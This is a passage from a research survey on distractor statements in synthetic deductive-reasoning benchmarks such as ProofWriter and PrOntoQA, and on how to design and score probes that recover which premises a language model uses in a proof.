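The earlier overlap calculation raises a third possibility, that small selection scores mostly reflect shared words. The data can't separate the three causes, because the number of statements, the imbalance and the number of competing statements all rise together. Adding only unrelated statements would help, because a word matcher would still mark the same statements as before. Any further loss of discrimination would then point to the averaging or to the model.

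### What the existing distractors test

Distractors make up most of the text in the generated datasets. Juran and colleagues found that 85 to 90 percent of the facts in a ProofWriter theory are never used. In FLD×2, about three-quarters of the context is distractor. PrOntoQA's five-hop problem about Alex has 12 distractors among its 18 sentences. The share is much lower in FOLIO, where about 38 percent of the premises are unneeded.

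Many of these distractors are easy to reject. In the theory about Fiona, the proof of "Fiona is green" does not use 21 of the statements, and 13 of those share no content word with the query.

PrOntoQA's generator adds one distractor to block a shortcut. Saparov and He noticed that without it, the property in the query would appear exactly once in the text, in a sentence such as "Every dumpus is not hot." A model could find that sentence, check it for "not", and answer without knowing whether Alex is a dumpus. InstructGPT predicted the answers almost perfectly when the problems had no distractors. Saparov and He therefore invent a category unconnected to the rest of the hierarchy, give it the opposite property, and insert the resulting sentence, in Alex's case "Every yumpus is hot," at a random position.

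This distractor prevents a model from answering by looking up "hot", but is only a modest obstacle for a probe because "yumpus" appears nowhere else in the prompt. A procedure that starts from "Alex is a zumpus" and follows the category names never reaches it. A harder version would give the yumpus its own chain of categories, as long as the real one but starting with a category Alex does not belong to.

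PrOntoQA also contains many rules that apply to Alex but don't help with the query. These caused most of InstructGPT's first errors in its written proofs. In the Alex problem, it correctly reached "Alex is a dumpus", then used "Dumpuses are vumpuses" instead of "Every dumpus is not hot." It later made an invalid step and gave the wrong answer. Its first error was a valid deduction, so a test that only checked whether steps were valid would have missed it. Saparov and He also found that the longer the model stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

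### Seven distractors for the Erin problem

A researcher can build harder tests by adding one kind of distractor at a time. Each row below adds one kind to the three statements that prove Erin is white.

| Type | Addition | Shortcut it defeats | Correct readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | Bob is quiet. | Marking everything | Unmarked |
| Same subject | Erin is kind. | Matching "Erin" | Unmarked |
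| Same conclusion | If someone is young then they are white. | Matching "white" | Unmarked |
| Converse rule | If someone is white then they are cold. | Following shared words in either direction | Unmarked |
| Rule missing one premise | If someone is cold and young then they are white. | Checking only some of a rule's conditions | Unmarked |
| Derivable but irrelevant conclusion | If someone is cold then they are quiet. | Marking every rule that applies to Erin | Outside the proof, even if the model derives "Erin is quiet" |
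| Second valid proof | Erin is kind. If someone is kind then they are rough. | Always reproducing the recorded proof | Whichever proof the model used |

The converse rule is a good test of direction because both of its attributes occur in the real proof. A procedure that follows shared words back from "white" goes straight to "cold" through this rule and reaches the fact in two links instead of three. It then wrongly marks the rule as used and gives the fact the wrong height. A reasoner doesn't need the rule because it doesn't need to derive that Erin is cold.

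The model's answer can be misleading when the problem includes the incomplete rule. The rule doesn't apply, because the theory doesn't include the fact that Erin is young, but a model that ignored this missing condition would still answer "true". The researcher should therefore prepare a second copy of the problem without "If someone is rough then they are white." In an open-world version, the correct answer to this copy is "unknown". If the model still answers "true", it is probably relying on the incomplete rule, and a probe that marks that rule may be describing the model accurately.

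If a probe finds a valid but irrelevant conclusion in the hidden states, such as "Erin is quiet", the model may have derived everything it could. A study should therefore report separately which conclusions are present and which of them affect the answer when removed.

Huang and colleagues extend this kind of distractor into a false chain that starts from the same attribute as the correct chain and has the same length. They measure the difficulty of their synthetic problems by lookahead, the number of levels a search from the start must explore to identify the correct next step. If "cold" led to "rough" and then "white", but also to "quiet" and then "kind", a search from "cold" would have to look past the first rule of each chain. With the same training budget, Qwen3-0.6B mastered a lookahead of 128 on problems with at most two chains, 72 with three and 64 with four, although the vocabulary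 also grew faster with three and four chains.

Working backward from the goal avoids this search, because only the correct chain ends there. A probe study that borrowed the design would need another false chain, one that ends in "white" but starts with something that isn't true of Erin.

The second valid proof tests whether the probe follows the model's reasoning or just the answer key, though it isn't strictly a distractor. Scoring has to count either proof as correct, as with other problems that have several proofs. Deleting "Erin is cold" from the prompt should leave the answer unchanged, and the readout should then show the proof through "Erin is kind".

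Distractors can also accidentally combine into proofs. Adding "Erin is young" as another fact about the same subject would make both the same-conclusion rule and the incomplete rule usable, so the researcher has to rerun the solver whenever the theory changes. It also helps to match each distractor to a used statement in length, sentence pattern and position, because a template baseline could otherwise tell them apart.

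The best match for a statement in the proof is the same statement used as a distractor for another query. Suppose the theory also says that Bob is young, young people are kind and kind people are quiet. For the query "Erin is white", Erin's three statements form the proof and Bob's are distractors. The query "Bob is quiet" reverses these roles. Averaged over both queries, only a statement's relation to the query indicates whether the proof uses it, because its wording, length and position are the same in both roles. RuleTaker and ProofWriter already include many questions about each theory, so some of their problems may allow this comparison without any new text.

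Writing distractors that are close to the question but irrelevant to the answer is harder in ordinary prose. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) does this with paragraphs about the same entity or property as the question. A method that succeeds on Erin's rules could next be tested on such material.

### What distractors change inside a model

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how distractor chains affect a model's answers and attention. In a typical prompt, an invented species belongs to a genus and that genus belongs to a family, and the model must name the species' family. A distractor chain gives the same kind of information about another species. The chains have the same form, so only the species named in the question shows which one matters.

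Adding one distractor chain halved the probability that Llama2-7B assigned to the correct answer. With more chains, the correct answer was about as probable as any particular wrong one, so the model was close to guessing among the families in the prompt. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one distractor chain each, it usually answered correctly with as many as four, which suggests that it had learned a general way to follow a chain.

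To see how such a change could happen, they trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on abstract versions of the task. Each prompt had five chains of the form A → B and B → C, and the model had to give the end of the chain that started with the queried symbol. For about 400 training steps, it learned only to guess among the five ends. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to nearly perfect after about 800 steps.

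During the guessing stage, the query's position attended about equally to the second symbol of every pair, whether that symbol was at the end of a chain or in the middle. Yet the model had already stopped guessing the middle symbols. A middle symbol is also the first symbol of a later pair, and the information passed on from that pair carried a negative signal that cancelled out the signal for guessing it. Attention weights would not reveal this, because they measure how much information moves between positions but not its content.

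After the first layer attached each symbol to the one before it, the trained model found the answer in two lookups. In the second layer, the query attended to the middle symbol of its own chain and copied it. In the third, it used that symbol to find the end of the chain. Such a mechanism needs one layer per hop, plus the first layer.

These two stages would make a good test for a probe because the architecture and prompts are the same, but only the later version follows the correct chain. A selection probe should do no better than chance on the early attention weights and nearly perfectly on the later ones. If a probe on hidden states recovers the chain equally well from both versions, it is probably computing the chain from the prompt.

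Guo and colleagues conclude that Llama2-7B also moves from guessing to sequential lookup, but they infer this from its output probabilities. Several internal mechanisms could produce near-equal probabilities, so testing the conclusion still requires intervening on particular attention heads, as Hong and colleagues did in Gemma.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models (2026)* offers another way to intervene, by searching for the smallest set of attention heads whose removal stops irrelevant sentences in the prompt from influencing the output. The same search could show whether the model needs a distractor that a probe wrongly marks as part of the proof. If switching off the heads that attend to "Erin is kind" removes the mark but leaves the answer and the rest of the recovered proof intact, the model was attending to the distractor without needing it.

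Distractors have a different role when the facts come from training instead of the prompt. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) put two connected facts in the same training document and separated them with either extra details about the same people or facts about others. Even with ten distractors between them, the model predicted two-hop answers better than chance. This result is evidence about learning from documents, but only weak evidence about selecting premises, since the test question does not come with a theory to search.

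### Near misses that a solver has checked

PROOFPLANT, the program by Juran and colleagues that generates proofs of a requested shape, can also produce several of the harder distractors. The user can choose irrelevant derivations, near misses, or both. A near miss is one premise short of proving the goal, like the rule about people who are cold and young.

The program builds the intended proof backward from the goal and then adds the distractors. After that, a solver confirms the answer, and another procedure recalculates which steps are mandatory. If a distractor has made a planned step unnecessary, the program rejects the problem and tries again. The program succeeded on 99 to 100 percent of requests for proofs of 20 to 60 steps in two of its logics. A user can also ask for a problem with several valid proofs, and then only the steps those proofs are meant to share have to be mandatory.

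Near misses can reveal that a model ignores a missing premise, which ordinary test questions would not. Juran and colleagues made groups of three problems: one that could be proved, one without a necessary premise, and one with a negated query. The small models they had trained got all three right in at most 34 percent of 201 groups, often because they still answered "true" after the premise was removed. If a probe recovers the same proof with and without that premise, the probe may be accurately reading a model that doesn't check for the premise. A study of deduction should therefore score near misses only where the model answers correctly both with and without the premise.

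Models that write out their proofs have trouble with distractors as well. After training on PROOFPLANT problems, Qwen3-0.6B produced almost no minimal proofs on FLD×2 or ProofWriter because it cited unneeded premises. Testing only whether the cited premises are sufficient doesn't penalize the unneeded ones. The same applies to probes, so researchers should report precision alongside any test of sufficiency.

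PROOFPLANT's checks cover the logic but not the English, which comes from templates, so its distractors still need checking against a template baseline.

### Keeping the ratio fixed

Replacing distractors instead of adding them makes it possible to compare distractor types without the effects of class imbalance. For the two-rule Erin problem, every theory could have 24 statements, three of them used. The first version has 21 unrelated distractors. Later versions replace some of these with an equal number of same-subject facts, converse rules or near misses. The number of statements, the ratio of used to unused statements and the scores of uninformed probes stay constant, so a drop in the recovery score has to come from the type of distractor.

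Overall F1 is a poor summary because it depends on how many hard distractors a theory contains. Suppose a probe marks all three statements used in the proof and every converse rule, but nothing else. Its F1 is 0.86 with one converse rule and 0.46 with seven, although it makes the same mistake each time. Researchers should therefore report the share of each distractor type that the probe marks, which is 100 percent for converse rules in both cases. They should report the same shares for the overlap scorer, because the distractors that matter most are those that it marks and the main probe does not.

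Comparisons between proof depths need similar care. In a theory of 17 statements, a one-rule proof uses two and a five-rule chain uses six. Marking every statement as used gives an F1 of 0.21 for the first and 0.52 for the second, so recovery could appear to improve with depth only because deeper proofs use more of the theory. The proportion of distractors can also vary with depth in training data. When Juran and colleagues gave their shallow and deep training problems equal numbers of premises, the shallow ones had more distractors. A model trained on the shallow problems scored 62 percent on FLD×2, but 54 percent when those training problems had no distractors.

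Using longer theories for deeper proofs would restore the ratio of used statements to distractors but make length a problem again. A better approach is to give the model the whole theory and score the used statements against an equal number of randomly drawn distractors, averaging over many draws. Each distractor type has to make up the same share of the distractors at every depth. The chance that a used statement ranks above an unused one is also worth reporting, because changing the ratio alone doesn't affect it.

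The imbalance is far worse for edges. Zhong and colleagues build their graphs only from statements in the proof, so the probes never have to reject a distractor, even though the prompt contains them. The proof that Fiona is nice has six statements, which form 15 pairs, seven of them with an edge. Including the theory's 13 unused facts would raise the number of pairs to 171. Predicting an edge for every pair would then give an F1 of 0.08 instead of 0.64, and the average precision of random guessing would fall from about 0.47 to 0.04.

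Zhong and colleagues compensate for imbalance during training by giving more weight to pairs with an edge. This keeps the probe from predicting "no edge" for every pair, but it doesn't make test scores comparable across different ratios of pairs with and without an edge. A stricter version of their test would include the unused facts and irrelevant conclusions such as "Erin is quiet", and report how often the probe connects each kind to the proof.
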